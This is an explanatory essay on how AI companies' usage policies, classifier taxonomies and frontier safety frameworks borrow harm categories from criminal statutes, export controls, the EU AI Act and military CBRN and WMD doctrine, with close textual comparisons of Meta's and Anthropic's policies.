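# How Legal and Military Definitions of Harm Shape AI Usage Policies

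## Usage policies, classifiers, safety frameworks and the law they draw on

An AI usage policy, or acceptable use policy, is a company's rules for what customers may do with its AI models. The larger developers also run classifiers, which are models that label prompts or replies by category of harm so that the company can block, log or review them. They publish frontier safety frameworks, which are plans for detecting and responding to dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models.

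Usage policies, classifiers and safety frameworks all require someone to decide what counts as harm, and many of the categories they use are older than AI. "Unauthorized access" comes from computer crime law. "Critical infrastructure" comes from government lists of industries that need protection. "Weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) has a long history in arms control, and "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) is a military grouping of hazards. A borrowed category is a harm category in an AI company's document whose wording or boundaries come from law or military doctrine. Legislators, diplomats and military officers drew those boundaries for their own purposes, and AI companies now apply them to machine-generated text.

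### Usage policies

Websites and social media platforms had acceptable use policies long before AI companies did. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 study by Klyman for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, compared the policies of 30 AI developers. The developer writes the policy and makes it binding by contract, through its terms of service or the model's license. The usual penalty for breaking it is therefore a restricted or closed account. A violation can lead to prison only if the same act is also a crime.

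Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to the company's Claude models, including through a cloud provider or another company's product. A Safeguards Team monitors use, and Anthropic may warn users or slow, limit, suspend or close their accounts. People who break OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, can lose access to ChatGPT and the company's other services, but they can appeal.

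Both companies exempt some customers from some rules. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to specific partners and requires approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence work. Anthropic may sign contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. Klyman saw a problem with such private arrangements because the company and its client know where the model is in use, while regulators and the public may assume that the published policy is complete.

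When Klyman wrote, outsiders could see little of how companies enforced their policies. In a 2023 Stanford survey of ten leading developers, three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users any justification when they did so. Those figures are old, and Anthropic and OpenAI now describe at least their penalties in the policies themselves. Enforcement is harder for developers that let people download their models, because they cannot cut off someone who runs a copy on their own computer. As of 2024, the use restrictions in the best-known family of licenses for such models had not been tested in court.

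These policies draw on law most plainly through a catch-all ban on illegal use. As Klyman pointed out, the ban ties the policy to statutes that may change, so what the policy prohibits can change without anyone editing it. Some policies match government rules more closely. Baidu and DeepSeek, for example, forbid users to generate content that subverts state power or undermines national unity, in terms that directly parallel Chinese regulatory guidance.

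A usage policy governs the people who use a model. Developers also have a separate set of rules, which Klyman calls a model behavior policy, for what the model itself will and will not produce. They implement these rules by training the model to refuse or by running a classifier alongside it.

### Classifiers and hazard taxonomies

Llama Guard 4, a classifier Meta designed to work with its Llama models, is a useful example because its instructions are public. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the deployer's software sends the classifier a list of forbidden categories and the conversation so far, with instructions to assess only the last message. The classifier returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories it finds. A deployer can run it on the user's request, on the main model's reply, or on both.

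The hazard taxonomy is the list of categories with their definitions. Meta's default has 14 entries, starting with violent crimes, non-violent crimes and sex crimes. Non-violent crimes include property crimes such as burglary. Whoever deploys the classifier can rewrite the entries. A main feature of *SingGuard* (2026), a classifier for text and images, is that an operator can narrow, extend or replace the active rules to suit a product or a region's constraints. *ConsisGuard* (2026) has a taxonomy modeled on an earlier one that combined different countries' policies on language models.

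Outside bodies also write taxonomies. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) presents a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs tests for the AI industry. A working group, open to anyone but made up mostly of researchers and engineers, chose the benchmark's 12 hazard categories by consensus. They include violent crimes, sex-related crimes, defamation and indiscriminate weapons. Ghosh and colleagues state that the group did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. A classifier built on such a list can recognize a reply that would help a burglar, but it does not estimate how likely a burglary is to follow.

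A classifier blocks an answer rather than binding the user as a contract does, and Anthropic notes that a block does not by itself indicate a violation of its policy. Users whose legitimate work triggers the filters can apply for adjusted safeguards through the company's verification programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a set of obligations that a company places on itself. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce one, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, not all of them from the original sixteen.

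Most of the frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. METR found them in nine of the twelve documents. OpenAI, for instance, has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. The dangers that appear most often in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

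For their first years, these documents depended almost entirely on the companies keeping their promises. Anthropic still describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. The checks are internal governance and, for some risk reports, outside review.

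Safety frameworks are starting to gain some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. In response, OpenAI (2026) released a second document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for practices that go beyond legal requirements. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

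Companies have also influenced legislators. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### Where the categories come from

AI companies seldom cite a source for a harm category, so readers mostly have to infer it from the wording. Most of what the companies borrow comes from four bodies of law and practice.

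Criminal statutes are the easiest source to recognize, because taxonomies such as Meta's use the names of crimes as labels. Safety frameworks also draw on them. OpenAI's definition of "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down a model, includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Much of the language on weapons draws on treaties and export-control lists. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bind states, which then pass their own laws to cover individuals. An export-control list names goods, software and technical information that exporters need a license to send to certain destinations. Many of these items are dual use, which in export law means that they have both civilian and military applications. AI companies use "dual use" more loosely, for anything with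 both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* applies the term to the capabilities the company tracks as dangerous, because it expects benefits from them too.

Governments also designate certain sectors as critical infrastructure. A 2013 US presidential directive named 16, including energy and water, and assigned each to a federal agency to organize its protection. The directive created no crime. Anthropic's ban on compromising critical infrastructure names some of the same systems, such as power grids, water treatment facilities and telecommunication networks, and so applies a category used to plan their defense to restrict what customers may do.

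The term CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) comes from military doctrine, the written guidance by which armed forces train and operate. The grouping makes sense for troops, who need detectors, protective suits and decontamination for all four hazards, whether an enemy or an accident released them. Some users add explosives and write CBRNE, which widens the range of weapons covered. Ghosh and colleagues list cluster munitions beside nerve gas and fission bombs, and OpenAI uses CBRNE in its usage policy but CBRN in its governance framework.

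### Legal definitions and threat models

A legal definition of an offense has several parts, as burglary shows. In much of the United States, burglary means entering a building without permission while intending to commit a crime inside. The conduct is the entry. The mental element is the intent or knowledge a person must have for the act to be a crime. In burglary it is the intent to steal or commit another crime, which a drunk person who enters the wrong house by mistake lacks. Authorization is the occupier's permission, and an entry made with it is not burglary. In computing, the system owner's permission similarly separates security testing from criminal hacking. Exemptions cover people such as firefighters, who may enter without permission. Jurisdiction determines which version of the rule applies. For example, California extends burglary to locked cars, but many other states do not.

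Lawmakers combine these parts so that a court can decide whether to blame a particular person for a particular act. With small changes, the same parts can be used to decide whether to permit an act in advance, as when an export licensing office asks who wants to export what, to whom and for what purpose.

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, what now stops them and how AI would change that. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons contains a short threat model for harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. The steps run from designing an agent to dispersing it. The scarcity of world-leading specialists, of whom there may be a few hundred, now holds such a team back. The threshold is met if a model can stand in for the specialist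 the team would otherwise have to recruit.

In that account, the model provides uplift, the ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what their other resources give them. Testers can estimate it by giving some novices access to the model and comparing their work with that of novices without access. The result depends on the baseline, and companies choose different ones. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in the threshold just described, suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows for a comparison with other public models at the time of release. If those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, the company considers the risk added by its own release likely to be low. The same model could therefore show large uplift over an old baseline but hardly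 any over its current rivals.

Threat modelers try to predict which abilities would make a disaster more likely and to interrupt the path to it. They work before anything has happened, do not assess guilt, and will mostly never identify the people involved. Google derives its thresholds by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then determining the minimum set of capabilities that a model would need to cause it.

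The two methods can give different answers to the same request. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to open a common household lock without the key, and mentions that he wants to take his ex-wife's jewelry while she is at work. The legal test clearly supports refusing, because he has no permission, he has announced his intent, and a person who knowingly helps a burglar can share the guilt. A threat model of household burglary gives a weaker case for refusing. The loss at stake is one woman's jewelry, and the explanation adds very little to what the man can already do, since library books and online videos teach lock picking and a burglar can force a window instead.

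Suppose a licensed locksmith wants help finding a silent bypass for a high-security lock that thousands of pharmacies use. Nobody has published one. She owns one of these locks and tests locks for a living, so she is breaking no law. A threat modeler would worry more about her question than about his, because burglars were kept out by not knowing the bypass, and written instructions would let anyone who obtained them open all of those pharmacies' doors.

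Ghosh and colleagues give the people who grade chatbot replies for their benchmark one rule about the mental element and another that is close to a rule about uplift. Under the first, generic, widely available information is acceptable unless the user shows malicious intent. Under the second, obscure information that enables a crime is unacceptable even when the user shows no such intent. A grader who applied both rules would probably fail helpful replies to both the man and the locksmith, but pass the same lock-picking basics for a stranger who had lost his keys.

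## How legal wording can be traced in AI usage policies

A reader usually has to compare the policy with the law to trace a borrowed category to its source. The company's staff may have copied the legal text themselves or taken the phrase from another company that did.

Evidence that a policy borrowed from law comes in four grades. The strongest is the policy naming a statute. Near-verbatim wording is almost as strong, provided the two texts share a run of words, or an unusual list in the same order, that separate drafters would be unlikely to choose. A shared label is weaker, since a company can use a legal term such as "material support" without adopting anything the law attaches to it. Mere resemblance is the weakest, since a company can arrive at the same rule as a legislature, such as a ban on fraud, without consulting a statute.

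The grades measure how likely it is that the law was the source, not how much of the law the company kept. Even a policy that names a statute can use it for a purpose its legislators never considered.

### The statutes in Meta's Llama policies

Meta lets people download its Llama models under a license that comes with an acceptable use policy. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, and one item under that heading cites three American laws and regulations. The item covers military and nuclear uses, espionage, and materials or activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), through which the State Department controls exports of military goods and technical data. It also covers anything subject to the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which applies the biological weapons treaty to individuals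 in the United States, or to the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997, which does the same for the chemical weapons treaty.

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* contain the same item but name only ITAR, so Meta added the two Acts between the release of Llama 3 in April 2024 and that of Llama 4 a year later. None of the three policies explains the choice of laws. The earlier two already banned uses related to warfare and "illegal weapons", but readers had to infer that those words covered nerve agents.

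Meta's Llama policies contain mistakes in the titles of the laws and regulations they cite. All three policies omit the "in" from "International Traffic in Arms Regulations". Meta also cites the chemical weapons law by a 1997 title, which belonged to an earlier Senate bill. The law Congress passed has 1998 in its title. Editors of old manuscripts use repeated mistakes to work out which scribe copied from which, and the missing "in" likewise suggests that Meta wrote each new Llama policy by revising the last one.

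Meta's policy names ITAR as the source of its boundary but uses the regulations for a different purpose. ITAR is mainly a licensing system, while Meta uses its scope to define what the policy excludes, regardless of licensing. An engineer whose employer holds the right export license can legally send drawings of a missile part to an approved foreign buyer. On its face, Meta's item still excludes her work, because the drawings are "subject to" ITAR whether or not anyone has a license for them.

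The same sentence is hard to apply to the two Acts, which make it a crime to develop or possess certain weapons but do not prohibit peaceful research. For example, the policy does not settle whether a vaccine researcher's work with a dangerous pathogen is "subject to" the 1989 Act. She could argue that it is not, because its purpose is peaceful, while a cautious lawyer at her company could argue that the pathogen is what the Act regulates.

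### Anthropic's policy and Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists the AI practices that the EU bans outright. Anthropic's usage policy never mentions Article 5, but several of its clauses cover the same practices in similar words. Anthropic's archive of past versions helps to date those clauses. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists five versions, which took effect in September 2023, on June 6 and June 26, 2024, in September 2025 and on November 12, 2026. The oldest listed is Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023). There were probably earlier versions, since a copy of the 2023 text included in some contract exhibits is labeled "Version 1.4".

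| Practice | Article 5 of the AI Act | Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic, June 6, 2024 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting people by biometric data | Bans inferring a fixed list of sensitive traits | No clause | Bans inferring the same traits | Same as 2024 |
| Inferring emotions | Banned at work and in education, with a medical and safety exception | No clause | Banned everywhere, with no exception | Banned everywhere, with a medical and safety exception |
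| Manipulative techniques | Banned if they distort behavior and risk significant harm | No clause | Banned, with no test of harm | Same in substance |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | Covers age, disability and social or economic situation | No equivalent clause | Names the same grounds | Same grounds, plus examples |
| Social scoring | Banned if the score leads to certain kinds of unfavorable treatment | Banned for businesses | Banned for everyone | Banned without notification or consent |

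The clause on biometric data is the clearest case of near-verbatim wording. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a law firm's copy of the AI Act provision, lists race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. Anthropic's policy lists the same traits in the same order. An American company worried about face-scanning software would be more likely to think of race than of trade union membership, which European data protection law has long treated as sensitive. The order also points to the AI Act rather than the EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which puts union membership after religious belief.

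Anthropic left out the Act's exception for labeling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Suppose a hospital wants to sort a licensed set of patient photographs by race to check that its skin cancer detector works equally well for everyone. The hospital could cite that exception under the Act, but under Anthropic's policy it would have to rely on a more general allowance for aggregated or anonymized analysis.

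Anthropic's clause on emotions moved closer to the Act over time. In June 2024 Anthropic banned all systems for inferring people's emotions. The current version adds an exception for medical or safety reasons, as the Act does. It also replaces "people" with "natural person", but Anthropic was already using that legal term in unrelated clauses in 2023, so the exception is much stronger evidence that the wording came from the Act. Anthropic did not adopt the Act's limit to workplaces and schools, so a shop that scanned customers' faces for signs of boredom would break Anthropic's rule but fall outside that part of Article 5.

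The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behavior. Anthropic shortened this to subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behavior by impairing decision-making, and dropped the Act's conditions. Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) says these include a danger of significant damage and an exception for common and lawful business practices. An online shop that shows buyers a false countdown to the end of an offer would probably fall under Anthropic's clause, but the harm to each buyer may well be too small for Article 5. Other consumer law could still apply.

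In the clause on vulnerable people, the June 2024 policy and the Act share nine consecutive words: "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The current policy keeps the phrase, adds a comma, and gives pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection as examples.

The ban on social scoring is harder to trace, because Anthropic had one in September 2023, before the EU had agreed on a final Act. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) recounts that the European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, already prohibited certain social scoring systems. It referred to evaluating people's "trustworthiness" based on their social behavior. Legislators later cut "trustworthiness" from the ban, but Anthropic's clause still has it, so the 2021 draft may be the source. Anthropic's staff could also have picked up the word from English-language coverage of China's social credit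 system, which used it constantly.

Anthropic's current clause also differs from the EU's Article 5 in that it depends on whether people knew about or agreed to the scoring. Article 5 depends on how the score affects them, such as through unfavorable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. If a city told residents that it would use their social media posts to decide who got a parking permit, the notice might satisfy this one clause of Anthropic's policy, but it would not satisfy Article 5.

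Together, the biometric, manipulation and vulnerability clauses make it very unlikely that Anthropic drafted them independently of the EU AI Act. All three were missing from its policy in September 2023 and present in June 2024, three months after the European Parliament approved the final Act. Anthropic mostly kept the Act's descriptions of the banned practices and dropped the conditions that limit the bans, so its rules are often broader than the law.

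### Labels and resemblances

Anthropic bans providing "material support" to people or groups associated with violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behavior, a term that also appears in American criminal law. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly provide "material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organization that the State Department has designated. The legal definition includes money, lodging, training, expert advice and weapons, but excludes medicine and religious materials.

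In June 2024, Anthropic's policy prohibited users from generating content to "depict support" for extremist groups, which would cover a poster that praised a militia. The newer wording, "material support", suggests practical help. It is a well-known legal term, and Anthropic probably chose it deliberately. But Anthropic did not adopt the law's official list of organizations, its definition of the term or its requirement of knowledge. A user who planned a fundraiser for an American neo-Nazi group would therefore break Anthropic's rule, even though the group is neither foreign nor on the list.

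It is also unclear whether Anthropic means "material support" in its full legal sense. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that the government could treat teaching a designated terrorist group how to petition the United Nations or settle disputes peacefully as material support. Most people would not guess that the term covers such teaching. An aid worker who asked Claude to help write such a course could not tell from the policy whether Anthropic meant to follow the court's interpretation.

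There is even less evidence that the label "high-risk" came from law. In 2023 Anthropic banned businesses from using Claude for automated decisions about people's jobs, housing or credit. In 2024 it began to allow these uses if a qualified person reviewed the output and the business disclosed its use of AI, and it called them high-risk use cases. The AI Act also has a high-risk tier, in which it permits AI systems but attaches duties. The two lists overlap on employment, education, credit and insurance. Anthropic's current list has 11 areas, including public benefits and asylum, which are also in the Act's tier.

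The overlap could easily have another cause. American discrimination law has covered jobs, housing and credit since the 1960s and 1970s, and Meta names all three in its clause on discrimination. Anyone listing decisions that can ruin a person's life would also probably choose much the same areas.

### Surveys of policies in 2024

Two surveys from 2024 covered many more companies and show how far the pattern extended beyond Meta and Anthropic at the time. Companies have since rewritten many of the policies.

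Klyman's survey of 30 developers contains another close match with the AI Act. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, restricted "real time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Article 5 of the Act describes the practice in almost the same words, and the institute kept the quotation marks around "real time". Nineteen of the 30 developers had their headquarters in the United States, and Klyman thought that differences in the laws where developers operated helped explain why their policies differed.

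However, the law was a poor predictor of which harms a policy named. All 30 developers restricted unlawful uses in general, but only six explicitly prohibited content related to weapons, which most countries regulate heavily. Four prohibited content that promotes eating disorders, a subject with much less law to copy. Eight restricted legal, medical or financial advice.

Klyman also found that companies copied one another. Many developers of closed models used language similar to OpenAI's usage policy, which was one of the first. Several developers of downloadable models took terms from a family of ready-made licenses, and Google's policy for its Gemma models somewhat resembled those terms. A legal phrase can therefore reach a company's policy through several other companies, and that company may never have looked at the law.

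*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compared 16 policies from nine AI developers with eight government documents. The developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Cohere, Mistral, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Baidu. The government documents were the EU's AI Act and GDPR, five Chinese regulations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

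The researchers coded the documents by hand, reading every line, grouping related passages, and giving each distinct risk a common name. They did not use language models, which might have invented content. They identified 314 specific risks and grouped them into 45 categories, then grouped those into 16 broader categories, and those into four. The taxonomy later supplied the categories for AIR-Bench, a safety test for language models.

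This method works well for comparing the subjects that policies cover but poorly for tracing their wording. For example, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, while Google prohibited the unlicensed practice of a profession. The researchers put both under advice in heavily regulated industries. This shared category hides the difference between OpenAI's requirement for human review and Google's wording, which is close to professional licensing law and even closer to Meta's clause on the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession". An overlap in the AIR taxonomy is therefore evidence that policies resemble each other, and finding stronger evidence of a connection would require checking the original texts.

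Companies and governments overlapped most on privacy and crime. Every set of company policies covered privacy violations, sensitive data, criminal activity and harassment. The EU, the United States and China all covered the first three as well. (The researchers put the number of categories common to all three governments at seven, but their list has ten.)

All three governments addressed unfair market practices, but among the companies only DeepSeek and Baidu did. No company prohibited uses that disempower workers, a concern in Biden's executive order. The order directed federal agencies and mostly did not bind AI companies, which may be why the companies had no matching clause. Of the three jurisdictions, only China regulated disruption of social order, and only DeepSeek and Baidu had rules against it.

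The researchers concluded that companies prohibited a wider range of risks than governments regulated. They found this partly because they chose developers whose policies listed risks in detail and left out Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, whose policies they considered too general. A sample of typical policies might have covered a narrower range.

Company policies matched government rules most closely in China. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies each covered more than 90% of the 20 risk categories in China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which applied to both companies. The study identified two omissions, unsafe autonomous systems and advice in regulated fields. The companies handled these with disclaimers that left the risk with the user.

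Klyman's comparison with official guidance showed that the wording also matches. But much of that language is far older than generative AI. Since 2000, China's rules for internet services have forbidden content that subverts state power, undermines national unity or damages the honor of the state. The words DeepSeek and Baidu use clearly come from Chinese law, but the companies could have taken them from any of several laws or from an older website's terms of service.

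Counting phrases that match legal wording can understate how much a policy depends on the law. As of 2024, the French company Mistral had no specific prohibitions on societal risks such as political manipulation or fraud and relied on a broad ban on illegal content. A search for borrowed phrases would find few in its policy, yet the policy depended on the law more completely than Anthropic's did, because it prohibited only what was illegal.

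### The reasons companies give

Even when a policy's wording exactly matches a law's, readers can't tell from the match why the company chose it. Anthropic might have copied from Article 5 of the EU AI Act to avoid fines, to reassure European customers, to save drafting time, or because it agreed with the EU, and the clause would read the same in each case.

The timing suggests that compliance with the EU AI Act was one reason for Anthropic's new clauses. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, the notice that introduced the 2024 rewrite, also announced that Claude.ai had become available in the EU. The Act's Article 5 bans took effect in February 2025, about eight months after the clauses did. But the notice mentioned neither the Act nor the biometric clause. It described the changes as refinements, more specific risk levels and new disclosure requirements.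 Anthropic also applied the clauses to users everywhere, although the Act would have required them only for uses it covers.

Law can affect a policy even when the policy uses none of the law's wording. The Llama 4 policy does not license the models that handle images as well as text to individuals or companies based in the EU, although Europeans may still use products that contain them. Meta gives no reason in the policy. European regulation is the obvious explanation, but comparing the wording of the two could not confirm it.

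Company statements are of limited help in tracing legal wording. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) gave "regulatory developments" as one reason for that year's changes, along with user feedback, product changes and enforcement priorities, but did not link particular regulations to particular clauses. It also omitted a change to the weapons clause. The 2025 clause, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the text of June 6, 2024 had not.

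Some policy changes have stated reasons unrelated to law. In 2023 Anthropic prohibited businesses from using Claude for political campaigning or lobbying, and in 2024 it extended the ban to everyone. Users complained that the ban interfered with policy research, civic education and political writing, and in 2025 the company narrowed it to deception, disruption of elections, and voter targeting. In November 2026 it also dropped the rule against personalized vote targeting, as Rijo noted.

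In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8, Anthropic presented its latest revision mainly as a clarification. The company said it had drawn on misuse observed over the past year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. State media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were spread across four sections, so it combined them into a new section on deceptive campaigns. It also expanded its weapons section. According to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), which relayed a report by The Verge, Anthropic had found several attempts to build guidance or control software for weapons.

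The wording of the new section supports this account. One clause prohibits seeding the sources behind search engine and AI answers with content that misrepresents its origin, which reads like a description of something Anthropic's investigators had seen. Other terms in the section, such as "sockpuppets" and "coordinated inauthentic behavior", come from social media moderation. The evidence behind the section also resembles a threat model more than a statute. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate uplift, meaning how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation.

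Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so outsiders cannot check whether they are typical or whether other pressures mattered more. Misuse in 2026 also cannot explain clauses that Anthropic wrote in 2024. Anthropic says that recent misuse informed its latest changes to the surveillance section, but the section's clause on biometric data still has the EU's list of traits, with trade unions listed before religion.

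## Weapons of mass destruction and the CBRN grouping

A company that wanted to copy a legal definition of "weapons of mass destruction" would have many to choose from. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University found that the US government had adopted 20 separate definitions, according to the military affairs site War on the Rocks. The Defense and State departments focus on nuclear weapons and a set list of chemical and biological agents. The FBI's definition covers any chemical or biological substance used to hurt people, as well as high explosives.

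Carus's survey included definitions from outside the US government. Some of the definitions surveyed treat WMD as another name for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Others add radiological weapons, or explosives as well, and the broadest include anything that causes massive disruption, such as a cyberattack.

### The UN, criminal and military definitions

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is older than the atomic bomb. The Archbishop of Canterbury used it in a Christmas message in 1937, when aircraft were killing many civilians in Spain and China with conventional bombs.

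The United Nations gave "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) a narrower meaning in 1948. Its Commission for Conventional Armaments defined the term to separate its own work from that of the commission that dealt with atomic energy. It resolved that WMD meant "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons", plus any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the others on the list. It classed all other weapons as conventional.

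The criminal definition, in section 2332a of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, is much wider. It covers weapons that use toxic chemicals to kill or seriously injure, weapons involving a biological agent or toxin, weapons designed to release dangerous radiation, and any "destructive device", a term from American firearms law that includes explosive bombs, grenades and mines. The section does not require mass destruction, so a grenade that could kill three people qualifies.

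Federal criminal law's broad definition of a weapon of mass destruction makes sense given how prosecutors use it. They can seek life imprisonment, or the death penalty if someone dies, for a person who uses such a weapon "without lawful authority". The law also covers threats, attempts and conspiracies. Prosecutors do not have to show that a bomb was as destructive as a nuclear weapon.

Congress passed the section in 1994 and has amended it several times. In 1998 it removed chemical weapons from this offense after making them a separate crime. It put them back in 2004, so for six years the federal crime of using a weapon of mass destruction covered hand grenades but not nerve gas.

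Military doctrine defines WMD by scale as well as type. The U.S. Air Force's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Operations* defines them as CBRN weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". The Pentagon's definition as of 2021 also excluded any means of delivery that can be separated from the weapon, so a nuclear warhead would count but the missile carrying it would not.

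The list can also grow by presidential order. In the White House's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), President Trump applied the label to illicit fentanyl and its core precursor chemicals. He argued that two milligrams can kill and that an organized group could turn the drug into a weapon for a large attack. The second point has some precedent. In 2002, Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theater by pumping in a gas that contained fentanyl derivatives, and more than 100 hostages died. But the hundreds of thousands of American deaths cited in the order were from overdoses.

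The order defines "illicit" by reference to drug law, so fentanyl in a hospital pharmacy is medicine but becomes a weapon of mass destruction if a thief takes it to sell. The order directs the attorney general to pursue trafficking cases and raises the question of whether the military should lend resources to law enforcement. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) objects to this possible military role, warning of militarized policing and abusive military action. The order did not change section 2332a, which only Congress can amend.

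If an AI company had simply banned help with "weapons of mass destruction, as defined by the US government", its weapons rule would have acquired a street drug in December 2025. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had that problem, because their weapons clauses don't use the phrase. Both use some form of CBRN. (They prohibit help with making street fentanyl anyway, under their rules on illegal goods and controlled substances.)

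Avoiding the term "WMD" seems wise. A forecast listed by NDU Press, the National Defense University's publisher, predicted that the definition of WMD would still be uncertain and controversial in 2030, and its value for analysis increasingly questionable.

### From NBC to CBRN and CBRNE

The term CBRN succeeded "NBC", short for the nuclear, biological and chemical warfare that NATO armies trained for during the Cold War. NBC was still in use in 2004, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Combating Weapons of Mass Destruction* cited a companion manual on operations in "Nuclear, Biological, and Chemical (NBC) Environments". The manual with the same number now has "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear" in its title.

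The new letter, R, stands for radioactive material that someone spreads without a nuclear explosion. The usual example is a dirty bomb, in which ordinary explosives scatter the material. Planners took this threat more seriously after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because a terrorist group might get hold of a hospital's radiation source but was unlikely to build a nuclear weapon.

The E in CBRNE came from disaster response. The Simons Center's *Department of Defense* listing includes a 2006 joint manual on "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and High-Yield Explosives Consequence Management". "Consequence management" means dealing with the aftermath. After a large truck bomb, rescuers face collapsed buildings, more casualties than the hospitals can take, and possibly an unidentified contaminant. It makes sense to have one plan and one set of teams for all of that, whether or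 not the five hazards are similar to make.

The Air Force manual is also largely about the aftermath. It warns that contamination could close airfields, protective measures could slow everyone down and casualties could overwhelm the medical staff. Even in the aftermath, the same protection doesn't work equally well against all four hazards. Masks and suits help against chemical and biological agents and keep out radioactive dust, but they do little against gamma rays. The only adequate protection against gamma rays is to stay far away, leave quickly or put something solid in between.

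Doctrine does cover prevention. The Air Force takes its overall approach from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2019), which describes three kinds of activity. "Pathway defeat" is meant to stop an enemy from acquiring the ideas, materials and equipment for a weapon. "WMD defeat" targets existing weapons and programs, and "CBRN response" deals with an attack. An AI company that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is doing something like pathway defeat, although the term it has borrowed, "CBRN", is the one the military uses for response.

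### What AI companies took over

OpenAI's usage policy forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". The policy doesn't define CBRNE, but the definition hardly matters because conventional weapons are forbidden too. For the same reason, the omission of "high-yield" from the E (explosives) doesn't change what users may do.

Anthropic's policy prohibits users from designing, making, acquiring or deploying "biological, chemical, radiological, or nuclear weapons, explosive or improvised explosive devices, or their precursors". Because an improvised device can be small, this grouping resembles the criminal statute more than the military definition, though Anthropic could have chosen it without consulting either.

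The criminal statute has an exception for explosives with peaceful uses, which Anthropic's clause lacks. American firearms law excludes from its definition of "destructive device" any device that was neither designed nor redesigned as a weapon. Anthropic lists "explosives" next to weapons among the things users may not develop or design. Read literally, the clause could stop a quarry engineer from using Claude to plan a blast, and its ban on acquiring precursors could stop a farmer from ordering ammonium nitrate fertilizer. Anthropic almost certainly doesn't intend this, and both people could point out that the section's heading is about weapons.

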